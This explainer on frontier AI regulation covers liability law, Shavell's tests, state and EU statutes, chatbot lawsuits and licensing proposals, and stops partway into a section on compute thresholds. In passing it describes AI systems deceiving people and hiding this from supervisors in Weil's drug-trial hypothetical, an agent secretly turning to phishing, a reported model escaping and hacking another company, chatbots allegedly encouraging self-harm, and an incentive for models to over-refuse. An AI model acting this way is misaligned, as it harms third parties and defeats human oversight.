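# Regulating AI through liability, licensing and strict limits: the case for and against restricting the technology

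## Ways to restrict a technology, and the law on AI today

Frontier AI regulation is the body of existing and proposed law on how companies build and release the most capable artificial intelligence systems. Most early AI rules dealt with particular uses, such as software that screens job applicants, and lawmakers turned to the models themselves only around 2023. As of December 2026, three American states and the European Union have passed rules on these models, but the US Congress has not. People who follow the subject disagree about nearly every next step, including whether to make developers pay for the harm their models do, whether to require government permission before release, whether to cap development altogether, and whether the benefits of any of these measures would outweigh the drawbacks.

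### Frontier models and their weights

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. The same model can draft a contract, debug a program and explain a blood test, so nobody can list all its uses in advance.

Underneath, it is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws from a Washington think tank, defines them as the values that scale the signals passing between the network's artificial neurons. To train the network, the developer starts with random weights, makes it predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing, and after each round adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Later rounds reward answers that people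 rate highly or that pass an automated check. Staff then test the model, add safeguards and release it.

A law on frontier models has to define which models it covers, and legislators have mostly done this by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The American state laws set the threshold at 10^26 operations. Thirty thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would take about 39 days of continuous running to reach it. Compute is a crude proxy for danger because it indicates little about what a model can do. But a developer can count it, and can know before training starts whether a planned model will cross the threshold.

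How a developer releases a model matters as much to the law as how it trains one. Many companies keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests. They can then watch for misuse, fix faults quickly, or switch the model off. According to *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), the US government's restriction of an Anthropic model in June 2026 in practice forced the company to end public access entirely. The company could do so because the model was on machines it controlled.

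Other developers publish their models' weights. Anyone with enough hardware can download these open-weight models, run them and retrain them, including to remove the safeguards. The developer can take down its own copy, but it can't reach the copies on other people's machines or make their owners install a fix. An order to withdraw the model therefore comes too late to recall those copies, although authorities can still take legal action against people who misuse them. Theft of the weights has the same result as publication, which helps explain why nearly all the frameworks CSIS compared require developers to protect their weights.

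### Four points at which the law can act

The main tools for restricting AI apply at different stages. Strict limits, such as a pause, a cap on training compute, or a ban on building systems past some level of capability, apply earliest. If they work, the model is never built. Licensing, which comes next, requires a developer to get a government body's approval before training a model, releasing it, or both. American law handles new medicines this way.

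Disclosure and audits take place alongside development and do not by themselves stop any of it. As Bullock describes the usual requirements, developers publish a safety framework, which explains how they look for catastrophic risks and what they do about them, and a model card, which describes what a model can do and how it performed in safety tests. They also report serious incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, to the government. In an audit, an independent reviewer checks whether the company follows its own framework and takes adequate precautions.

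Liability applies only after someone has suffered harm, although the prospect of paying is supposed to change behaviour earlier. *Liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008) sets out its two basic forms. Under negligence, an injurer pays only if it took less care than a court thinks reasonable, while under strict liability it pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Negligence is the ordinary rule, and courts keep strict liability mainly for unusually dangerous activities such as the use of explosives. A firm that meets the standard of care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so negligence gives it no reason to do less of a risky activity. Under strict liability, each extra unit of the activity adds its expected harm to what the firm can expect to pay.

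### Shavell's four tests

Economists compared these tools long before anyone wanted to apply them to AI. The standard treatment is *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), a working paper by Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School that the *Journal of Legal Studies* published in 1984. Shavell proposed four tests for deciding when society should rely on lawsuits after an accident and when it should impose safety rules beforehand. A restaurant shows how the tests work because it has two quite different hazards, wet floors that customers may slip on and food that may poison them.

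Liability has an advantage over rules when the business knows more about the risk than the regulator does, because it leaves the choice of precautions to the business. A restaurant manager, for example, knows when the floor is wet. But a public health agency probably knows more than a new restaurant owner about bacteria in undercooked chicken, which favours a rule.

A firm that cannot pay for the harm it causes is judgment-proof, and the threat of damages deters it only up to the value of what it owns. Most restaurants, for example, could compensate a customer for a broken wrist but not three hundred wedding guests for food poisoning. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites empirical studies of environmental liability that find strong evidence of this effect.

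An injurer may escape being sued. A customer who slips knows where it happened and whom to sue, but a diner who falls ill three days later may never connect the illness with the meal. In *Restraining ChatGPT*, Roee Sarel (2023) lists the conditions that keep victims from suing: harm so dispersed that no one person has reason to sue, harm that takes years to appear, and harm that nobody can trace to its source.

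The fourth test is what each system costs to run. Shavell's 2008 survey cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar a victim receives. But that money is spent only when harm has occurred, whereas inspectors have to visit even the clean kitchens. All four tests therefore favour liability for the wet floor. For the food, the first three favour inspection and hygiene rules, which are worth their running cost if outbreaks are bad enough. Shavell thought that the law broadly fits this pattern, leaving ordinary accidents mostly to the courts and regulating serious hazards to health or the environment directly.

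A companion paper, Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), puts the argument into algebra. A firm spends x on care, the probability of an accident p(x) falls as x rises, and an accident does harm h. Society does best when the firm picks the x that minimises

x + p(x)h.

A firm that faces only liability minimises something else:

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y),

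where q is the chance that victims sue and y is the value of the firm's assets. If q is below one, or y is below h, the firm takes too little care. Suppose better refrigeration costs the restaurant $50,000 and cuts the chance of a mass poisoning from 2% to 1%, and suppose a poisoning would do $10 million of harm. The purchase prevents $100,000 of expected harm, so it is worth making. An owner with only $200,000 to lose, however, saves at most $2,000 in expected damages, or $1,000 if half of all outbreaks go untraced. The owner keeps the old refrigerator.

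Regulation also fails in the model, but for a different reason. The regulator cannot see how risky each firm is, so it sets one standard to suit the average firm, which is too strict for safe firms and too lax for dangerous ones. Liability alone is best only when firms are certain to be sued for harm they cause and can all pay in full, while regulation alone is enough when the threat of being sued is very weak. In between, the best policy uses both. It typically sets a lower standard than regulation alone would need, because fear of damages leads the riskier firms to take more care than the standard requires.

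Sarel is less sure that combining regulation and liability works better than using one alone. A regulator may do less if it expects the courts to deter harm. And if complying with the rules protects a firm from being sued, the firm has reason to do only what the rules require, even where more safety would cost little. This second concern applies directly to any safe harbour, which protects firms from liability if they meet set conditions.

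Sarel also applied the four tests to ChatGPT and found that they mostly favored liability. Developers know more than officials about which precautions are available and what they cost, regulating a product that crosses borders is expensive, and a rich developer can pay for moderate harms. Only the third test raised problems for liability, since the harm from misinformation is spread thinly over many victims and the model may have changed by the time a case reaches court. But the article's running example is a lawyer who copies a chatbot's mistake into a brief. A larger accident would reverse the result of the second test, the developer's ability to pay. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* describes a hypothetical AI system that kills a million people, where the damages would bankrupt the developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy.

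The first test also leaves room for dispute. Developers know the most about their models, but Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage them from investigating and disclosing risks that nobody yet understands, which is work society depends on them to do. On the other side, LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, points out in a post that an approval system needs officials who can tell acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, which is hard while experts still dispute the underlying estimates. Liability can operate without that agreement. Much of the disagreement over AI law arises because some people have a faulty brief in mind and others an accident that kills a million people.

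### The law in December 2026

Opinion on regulating AI has swung twice in three years. In 2023, as CSIS recounts, OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models, President Biden issued an executive order on AI safety, and governments met in Britain for the first AI Safety Summit. California's legislature then passed SB 1047, which put duties on developers, computing providers and auditors and included a provision for shutting models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The Trump administration turned towards deregulation in 2025. Its AI Action Plan, published that July, opened with a call to remove "red tape and onerous regulation", and a December order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Senate, however, voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on such laws. The mood changed again in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release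 of Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, spoke of a process in which models reach the public only "after they've been proven safe". Bullock writes that officials even considered mandatory approval like that of the Food and Drug Administration, but the order issued in June called only for voluntary cooperation.

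The statutes that survived this period mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53 came first and is still the only one of the three state laws in force. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists its main duties: the most advanced developers must publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk with the state, report critical safety incidents, and respect whistleblower protections. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take the same approach. The comparison below draws on CSIS and on Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The New York start date comes from The Paypers' "New York RAISE Act" (November 2026), and the Illinois dates come from that article and Morrison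 Foerster's "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Start of 2027 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Optional | Optional | Yearly, from 2028 |
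| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $3 million for later violations |

All three define a frontier model by the 10^26 threshold and reserve their heaviest duties for large developers, which in California and New York means those with annual revenue above $500 million. They address catastrophic harm, which the American definitions set at more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, according to CSIS. None of them requires a licence or revives the shutdown provision of SB 1047. People who want compensation for harm still depend on ordinary accident law.

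It is unclear how much these laws demand in practice. A California State Assembly analysis called SB 53 "a very light-touch approach". Bullock thinks the light touch is on balance a good thing, but notes that xAI complies by publishing a framework that describes its precautions in cursory terms. Illinois goes furthest by making audits compulsory, but the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor, and the statute requires little more than "generally accepted auditing standards" and "demonstrated competence". Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their clients the least trouble.

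The European Union's AI Act, enacted in June 2024, is broader than the American laws. Since August 2, 2025, anyone who places a new general-purpose model on the European market has had to keep technical documentation, publish a summary of the training data and maintain a copyright policy. Developers of models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks they find, secure the weights and report serious incidents. The Act presumes this risk for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the European Commission can designate smaller models too. According to CSIS, the European rules also cover harms that American statutes leave out, such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine model developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever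 is higher. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses such as hiring software, but the proposal did not change these dates for general-purpose models.

Congress has not enacted a general law on frontier AI. "The strongest AI bills yet" (Transformer, December 2026) counted three major proposals, none of which had become law.

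## The case for liability: making developers pay for harm

A person injured by an AI model in the United States today has to sue under tort law, the general law of wrongful injury, which judges developed before computers existed. Some lawyers think this law, if courts or legislatures strengthened it, would control frontier AI better than any regulator could. A developer that expects to pay for the damage its models cause has a reason to prevent it and knows how to do so better than most officials. Opponents include companies that want less liability and scholars who doubt that lawsuits can prevent the worst accidents.

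### What a victim has to prove

Suppose a chatbot tells a user to take ten times the safe dose of a painkiller, and the user dies. If the family sues for negligence, it has to show that the developer owed the user a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable developer would have, and caused the death as a result. Bad advice alone doesn't prove carelessness, so the family has to identify a precaution the developer should have taken, such as testing the model on questions about medicines, and show that it would have prevented the answer.

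Courts readily find a duty of care where someone has died. But Ramakrishnan points out that negligence law protects people from purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. If a developer carelessly releases an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer, the customer may have no claim against anyone, since nobody can sue the agent either.

Under product liability, the family would have to show that the chatbot is a product, that the developer supplied it commercially, that it was defective, and that the defect caused the death. A defect can be a flaw in one particular copy, a missing warning, or a bad design, and with chatbots the argument is mostly about design. Some courts ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary customer would expect. The parents in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, claim that ChatGPT fails this test, according to *AI Companies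 Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a University of Minnesota law journal article. Other courts weigh the design's risks against its usefulness, usually by comparing it with a safer alternative, which in practice is close to a negligence test.

Product liability also doesn't apply when nobody has sold or distributed anything. If thieves steal a model's weights and use them in an attack, or a model that a company uses only internally breaks into someone else's computers, the victims have to rely on negligence law.

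Under strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, a developer can be liable however careful it was. The victim has to persuade the court that the activity carries a high risk of serious harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and that it isn't in common use. The victim then has to show only that the activity caused the kind of harm that makes it dangerous. Courts apply this rule to blasting with dynamite and keeping wild animals. The family in our example would probably fail this test, because mistaken medical advice is not an extraordinary danger. Ramakrishnan writes that ordinary negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers at present, so strict liability for frontier AI is mostly a proposal.

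### Weil's argument for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has made the fullest case for holding AI developers liable. *Your AI Breaks It?* starts from the questions that courts leave out of negligence cases. When a driver in an SUV runs over a pedestrian, the lawyers argue about whether the driver was speeding, drunk or texting. They don't argue about whether the trip was worth making or whether the driver needed such a heavy car. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, checking whether the developer used established safety techniques but not whether anyone should have released a model that nobody fully understands. Those techniques may not be good enough, because researchers do not yet know how to make very capable models reliably safe. A developer could therefore use all of them, cause enormous harm and owe no damages.

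Strict liability would make the same developer pay for harm and let it decide how to respond. It might fund new safety research, add a safeguard or postpone the release. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) argues that liability matters most for people who have no dealings with the developer. Unhappy customers can take their business elsewhere, but a stranger whose identity an AI agent steals cannot put pressure on the developer that way. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, for that situation. Suppose a user tells an agent to start a profitable business and it secretly turns to phishing. To make the developer pay, the victim would only have to prove that the conduct would be a tort if a human did it, and that neither the user nor any company that adapted the model intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it.

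Weil answers the worry that liability would slow innovation by arguing that it would do so only where the expected harm starts to rival the expected benefit, and that society should want developers to slow down at that point.

None of this deals with accidents too large for any company to pay for. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes charging developers for such risks before a catastrophe, when a smaller accident reveals them. In Weil's example, an AI system running a trial of a risky drug has trouble finding volunteers, so it deceives and pressures people into taking part and hides this from its human supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, $10 million in all. The jury concludes that deploying such a system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Weil would have the court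 award that $2 billion as punitive damages, or $20 million per participant, on top of ordinary compensation.

American courts would not award such damages today. They normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards above a single-digit multiple of the harm would be constitutional. Weil's award is two hundred times the harm. Weil thinks state courts could drop the malice requirement, and that legislatures certainly could. The jury would also have to quantify the risk of a catastrophe that never happened. Weil replies that any policy on AI risk depends on such an estimate, and that a jury at least makes it after seeing how the system failed.

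### A $200 million precaution

An example shows how much these additions matter. Suppose a developer can spend $200 million on a precaution that cuts the chance of a $50 billion accident from 1% to 0.4%. The precaution prevents $300 million of expected harm, so it is worth buying. But the developer can pay at most $20 billion before it goes bankrupt. Under strict liability, the precaution saves it only 0.6% of $20 billion, or $120 million, so it doesn't buy it. This is the judgment-proof problem from Shavell's tests, and it affects this developer even though the company is very rich.

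| Legal rule | What the precaution saves the developer | Does it spend the $200 million? |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, if it could pay in full | $300 million | Yes |
| Strict liability, with $20 billion to lose | $120 million | No |
| The same, plus insurance for the other $30 billion | $300 million | Yes |
| The same, plus $3 billion in punitive damages for each near miss | $300 million | Yes |
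| Negligence, if courts require the precaution | $200 million | Breaks even |
| Negligence, if courts do not require it | Nothing | No |

Weil would let legislatures make liability insurance compulsory. If the developer had to insure the $30 billion that it cannot pay itself, an insurer charging exactly the expected loss would set the premium at $300 million without the precaution and $120 million with it. That saving would be enough to make the precaution worthwhile for the developer. Even a policy covering about $13.4 billion beyond the developer's own assets would be enough. But the insurer has to be able to tell whether the precaution works, because the saving disappears if careful and careless developers are charged the same premium. Weil also accepts that a developer that can't get a policy and lacks enough spare capital could not deploy its model, which gives insurers some of the power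 of a licensing agency.

Punitive damages work only if small accidents, or near misses, come before the catastrophe. Suppose near misses are ten times as common as the catastrophe, and the precaution cuts their chance from 10% to 4%. An award of $3 billion per near miss adds $180 million to the developer's expected savings from the precaution, and the developer can afford to pay the award. The award has to be this large because nine times out of ten there is no near miss to punish. Weil's drug-trial figure is not scaled up to account for this, so it would deter fully only if a near miss were certain.

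If near misses were no more common than catastrophes, the award would have to be $30 billion, which would again bankrupt the developer. With a thousand near misses per catastrophe, the scheme can handle harms a thousand times larger than any insurable sum, but Weil concedes that with only ten it probably fails to deter the most extreme risks. Developers might also learn to prevent small failures without reducing the large risk. In our example, a cheap fix that cut near misses from 10% to 4% but did nothing about the catastrophe would save the developer the same $180 million in punitive damages. In an online discussion, Weil acknowledged this danger and proposed basing the award on how strongly the small harm is correlated with the large risk, though that would be hard to measure.

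The last two rows of the table show much of what Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree about. Ramakrishnan defends negligence partly because it can work better when an accident could bankrupt the developer. Under strict liability, a developer that takes the precaution still loses everything if the accident happens. Under negligence, it can argue that it took reasonable care, and perhaps owe nothing. In the example, that defense raises the value of the precaution from $120 million to $200 million, if courts count the precaution as part of reasonable care. If the precaution is too new for any court to demand, the developer has no reason to pay for it under negligence but still has some reason under strict liability.

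It is hard to know how new the useful precautions will be. In any case, Ramakrishnan thinks Weil underrates what courts can do. In 1951 a British judge, Lord Reid, said that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play it there. In 2014 Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company can be negligent simply for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. A jury could treat the release of a dangerous model the same way. In the cases Ramakrishnan found, AI developers all argued that they had taken reasonable precautions, and none argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent.

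### Two model bills

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from advanced technology, published two bills for state legislatures to adapt. One, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, would declare the development, training and release of frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity. Developers would be strictly liable if a model caused at least 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage within a year, or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The act would use the same 10^26 threshold as the existing state laws. If several developers contributed to the model, a victim could recover full damages from any of them. A company that published a model's weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes over the next five years, including those caused by other people's modified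 versions. The act would exempt universities, cloud providers, and businesses and individuals that only use a frontier model.

The bill contains neither compulsory insurance nor Weil's punitive damages, so the developer in our example would still gain only $120 million from a precaution that costs $200 million. Its thresholds also exclude the small accidents on which Weil's scheme depends, although victims of those could still sue under existing law. The bill would add the most deterrence where a developer can pay for the harm but a victim would struggle to prove fault, such as in a $5 billion accident.

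The companion bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, sets no minimum amount of harm, so the family in the painkiller case could use it. It would settle that a frontier model is a product, even when supplied as an online service, and treat the developer as its manufacturer. The family would still have to prove a defect. Judges would consider how well the developer had tested the model, whether it had guarded against misuse, and whether a person could realistically have stepped in to prevent the harm. The developer could escape liability by proving that someone else had altered the model in a way it could not reasonably have foreseen, and that the alteration had caused the harm. Complying with regulations would not by itself be a defence.

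### Is training a model like blasting?

Some people who take AI risk seriously have criticized the comparison with dynamite. *Some Underrated Reasons*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that activities such as blasting became a special legal category because people had seen the accidents, and experts and the public agreed about the danger, whereas neither was true of catastrophic AI risk. It adds that advanced AI might help a great many people, while a pet tiger mainly benefits the owner who creates the risk. The post recommends keeping a fault standard but making the developer prove that it was not at fault, as airlines must after some accidents. This would help victims who cannot find out what happened inside a company, and a careful developer could still win.

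Existing case law creates further difficulties. Ramakrishnan notes that courts have generally applied the doctrine to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. A gun shop, for instance, is not strictly liable for shootings. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, an activity in common use cannot qualify, and more companies acquire dangerous AI capabilities every year. It is also unclear which models the doctrine would cover. It might cover a model that can attack a power grid unaided, but a model that finds flaws in complicated software is a harder case, because defenders need it as much as attackers do.

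A legislature can remove the legal obstacles by passing a statute, as the Future of Life Institute proposes. Weil concedes that covering software would extend the doctrine significantly, but thinks it fits the rationale that some activities stay dangerous even when people conduct them carefully. One of the forum post's objections is also weaker now that the hazard is no longer purely hypothetical. Ramakrishnan reports that an AI model a frontier developer was using internally has since escaped and hacked into another company on its own. Nobody died, so the incident is far from the catastrophe that the model bill covers.

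The objection about benefits seems stronger. If a developer has to pay whenever someone uses its model's answer about safe doses to harm themselves, but gets none of the benefit when the answer keeps another user safe, it has good reason to make the model refuse such questions altogether. Weil proposes that the government subsidise the useful work separately, through grants, tax credits or prizes. But as Ramakrishnan replies, even a lavish general subsidy would leave the developer better off refusing that question. Only a payment for each useful answer would change that, and no government could run such a scheme. The objection applies most to everyday assistance, and much less to strict liability for, say, a model's ability to design a new pathogen.

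### Looking for risks, and proving who caused them

Ramakrishnan's most serious criticism, that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating risks, applies to every form of liability. Suppose a developer's researchers suspect that a new model encourages some users' delusions. If they investigate and write a report, it may become the best evidence against the company. The report helps prove that the model causes the harm and shows that executives knew, which can lead to punitive damages. A company that never investigated might be safer in court. The same problem arises with drugs and chemicals, but regulators can order companies to test those.

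Strict liability would help only a little. Victims would not have to prove carelessness to be compensated, but proof of it would still increase what a jury awards. Strict liability could also make it even riskier for developers to collect evidence about causation. A developer that runs a model on its own servers may hold logs showing that an attacker used it, whereas victims may never find out which published model an attacker ran at home. This gives the developer a reason to publish its model, which is the riskier kind of release. Under negligence, it also has to consider that a jury may blame it for that choice. The model bill's five-year rule for published weights is aimed at this problem, but victims would still have to identify which AI model was used.

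Liability law can give developers a stronger incentive to look for harm and keep records of what they find. Under the Future of Life Institute's product liability bill, developers would have to keep test results, logs and incident reports for six years, and a court could infer that any missing records were unfavorable to the developer. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that fail to look for harm or to hire independent investigators, and even personal liability for directors after a catastrophe. Lawsuits also make developers' internal decisions public. The complaint in *Raine* alleges that OpenAI compressed months of safety evaluation into one week in order to launch before Google. OpenAI responded that it had tested the model thoroughly.

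Still, a rule about keeping test results cannot make a company run the right tests, and Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability would be enough. Ramakrishnan's 2024 *Wall Street Journal* article, "Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI", argued that direct regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. By 2026 they were emerging, and Ramakrishnan now wants independent parties with the legal power to check developers' work before anyone suffers harm. This position is compatible with much of Weil's, since both want developers to pay for harm, but they disagree about how much liability can achieve.

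Victims also have to prove causation, which Weil argues is especially hard under negligence because the plaintiff must show that a particular missing precaution would have prevented the harm. Nobody can trace the path from a skipped test to a harmful answer through billions of parameters. Ramakrishnan replies that courts have dealt with this before. When a manufacturer fails to print a warning, many courts presume that the customer would have followed it. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court allowed a finding of causation where the negligent act had raised the risk of a certain kind of accident and that kind of accident then happened. These precedents help once it is clear that a certain model was involved. They help less in a suicide case where the person was already ill, as OpenAI says was true in *Raine*, and even strict liability would leave open whether the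 model caused the death.

### The suits so far

The first important ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a Florida mother brought against the maker of Character.AI, a companion chatbot, after her teenage son killed himself. The company argued that product liability law did not apply to its software. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss the claim of defective design, as Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) recounts. The judge treated the chatbot as a product for claims about the app's design, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in the conversations. The ruling only allowed the case to continue. Character.AI and its co-defendant, Google, agreed in January 2026 to settle it along with four related cases, so no jury reached a verdict and no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

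Lawsuits against OpenAI have multiplied. On February 3, 2026, an order in the Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brought the California suits, twelve by the National Law Review's count, before one judge. The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves, and that OpenAI rushed it to market without adequate testing. They are suing for both negligence and strict product liability.

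It is uncertain whether California's courts will follow *Garcia*. In 2023 a state judge there held that social media platforms were not products, but let the negligence claims proceed. A federal judge in California decided the same year that some platform features were products. Plaintiffs may not need to win the argument over what counts as a product. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*.

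OpenAI is also contesting liability in three suits in a Florida federal court over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. It argues that ChatGPT is not a product and that its maker isn't liable when a criminal uses factual information, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. In one shooting case it also argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Such cases are closer than the suicide suits to the disasters that worry Weil, since the victims never used the model and were harmed directly by a human criminal.

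State governments have begun to sue as well. On October 14, 2026, eight attorneys general filed separate but coordinated complaints against OpenAI, many of them similar to the claims that Meta had settled in August (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Texas sued the same month under consumer protection law, accusing the company of releasing a chatbot that often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). These suits put pressure on developers, but they concern injuries that a large company can pay for, so they provide little evidence about whether liability would prevent a catastrophe.

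### What legislatures have done

American and European legislators have tried to settle by statute whether AI counts as a product. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue AI developers in federal court under rules modelled on product liability. Congress has not passed it. The SAFE AI Act, a newer discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

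The European Union first tried a separate law, the AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022. It would have kept the requirement of fault but made it easier for victims to obtain evidence and prove causation. The European Parliament and consumer groups had wanted strict liability, but according to the forum post, the Commission refused partly because it was not convinced that the risks were high enough. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 after concluding that agreement was unlikely.

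Europe's revised Product Liability Directive did survive, and it applies to products, expressly including software and AI systems, that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026. Victims must prove a defect, an injury and a causal link, but not fault. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the victim has shown it is likely. Compensation covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property and data. The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Manufacturers can generally defend themselves by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. That defence might protect developers in the case Weil worries about, where a model behaves in a way nobody knew how to predict.

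Illinois considered moving in the opposite direction with SB 3444, a bill supported by OpenAI that would shield developers from liability if they published safety reports. This safe harbour would be easy to qualify for, and a developer that did so would have much less to fear from an accident. It would therefore have even less reason to take the $200 million precaution than under ordinary strict liability. Publishing reports might help outsiders notice risks, but it does not require a developer to reduce them. Illinois enacted a different frontier AI bill, SB 315.

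## The case for licensing: approval before release

Damages cannot bring back the dead, and a large enough disaster may leave no solvent company to pay them. Supporters of licensing conclude that the law has to try to prevent the worst accidents before a model is released. The developer in the earlier example would not spend $200 million on a precaution under strict liability. If it needed a licence to release the model, and the licensing body required the precaution, it would have to spend the money or keep the model off the market. But officials would have to judge whether the precaution works, and they may know less than the developer.

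*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons why frontier models in particular might need rules that apply before any harm occurs. The white paper has 24 authors, some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them endorsed every claim. First, new abilities can appear unexpectedly, so a developer may discover a dangerous one only after release. Second, safeguards on a released model are hard to make reliable. Third, if the weights get out, the model can spread widely before the first accident prompts a regulator to act. The paper mentions a drug-discovery system that found more than 40,000 candidates when researchers asked it to look for toxic molecules. These included known chemical weapons and new compounds that the system predicted would be at least as deadly. The paper would leave such specialised systems to other laws, but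 the example shows how close a useful ability can be to a dangerous one.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, came to support binding rules later. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he writes that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might well have created paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic supported disclosure laws instead. The abilities of its Mythos model then convinced him that disclosure was no longer enough. He compares frontier models to aircraft, which regulators test before they carry passengers and can ground afterwards.

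### Early proposals

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should consider a new agency to license models above some level of capability. The agency could revoke the licences of developers that broke safety rules. That September the subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, published a short, similar framework. An independent body would license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To keep its licence, a company would have to test its models before release, manage their risks and report incidents. Because the licence would apply to the company, officials would not have to approve each new model.

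Congress did not enact the framework. In December 2024 Mitt Romney introduced a bill to create an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department (U.S. Senate, 2024). Hawley and Blumenthal then introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, under which the Energy Department would test advanced systems before they went on sale and Congress would use the results to decide on further rules. MIRI, a nonprofit that warns about superintelligent AI, notes in its commentary *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* that officials would have had 360 days to send Congress a plan. The plan could include licensing, a new agency, or even nationalisation.

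*Certified Safe* (2024), by Cole Salvador, proposes a more complete design. A developer would need approval before a large training run and again before release, and the regulator would keep monitoring the model afterwards. Salvador expected problems with developers releasing models without permission, with deciding what makes a model ready for release, and with running reliable experiments on it. The design illustrates what licensing involves, though no bill now in Congress follows all of it.

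### One model's path to release

A developer that plans to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations would be at twice the threshold in the American state laws. Its own count of operations determines whether the rules apply, so nobody has to exercise judgement at this stage.

Most proposals also test the company's size, and the details of the test determine which companies are covered. A start-up that spent $2 billion a year on AI research but had nothing to sell yet would escape the heaviest duties in California and New York because it had no revenue. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the proposal that the company published with Amodei's essay, would cover the start-up because it covers any company that spends more than $1 billion on AI research, even one without revenue. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July with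 Democrat Lori Trahan as co-lead, counts a developer as large only if it has both $1 billion of AI spending and more than $50 million of revenue over three years. Under that bill, the start-up would have to publish a report on its model, but it wouldn't need a safety framework or an audit.

Compute thresholds also wear out. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If a model takes C operations today, a developer could match it t months later with about

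C × 2^(−t/8).

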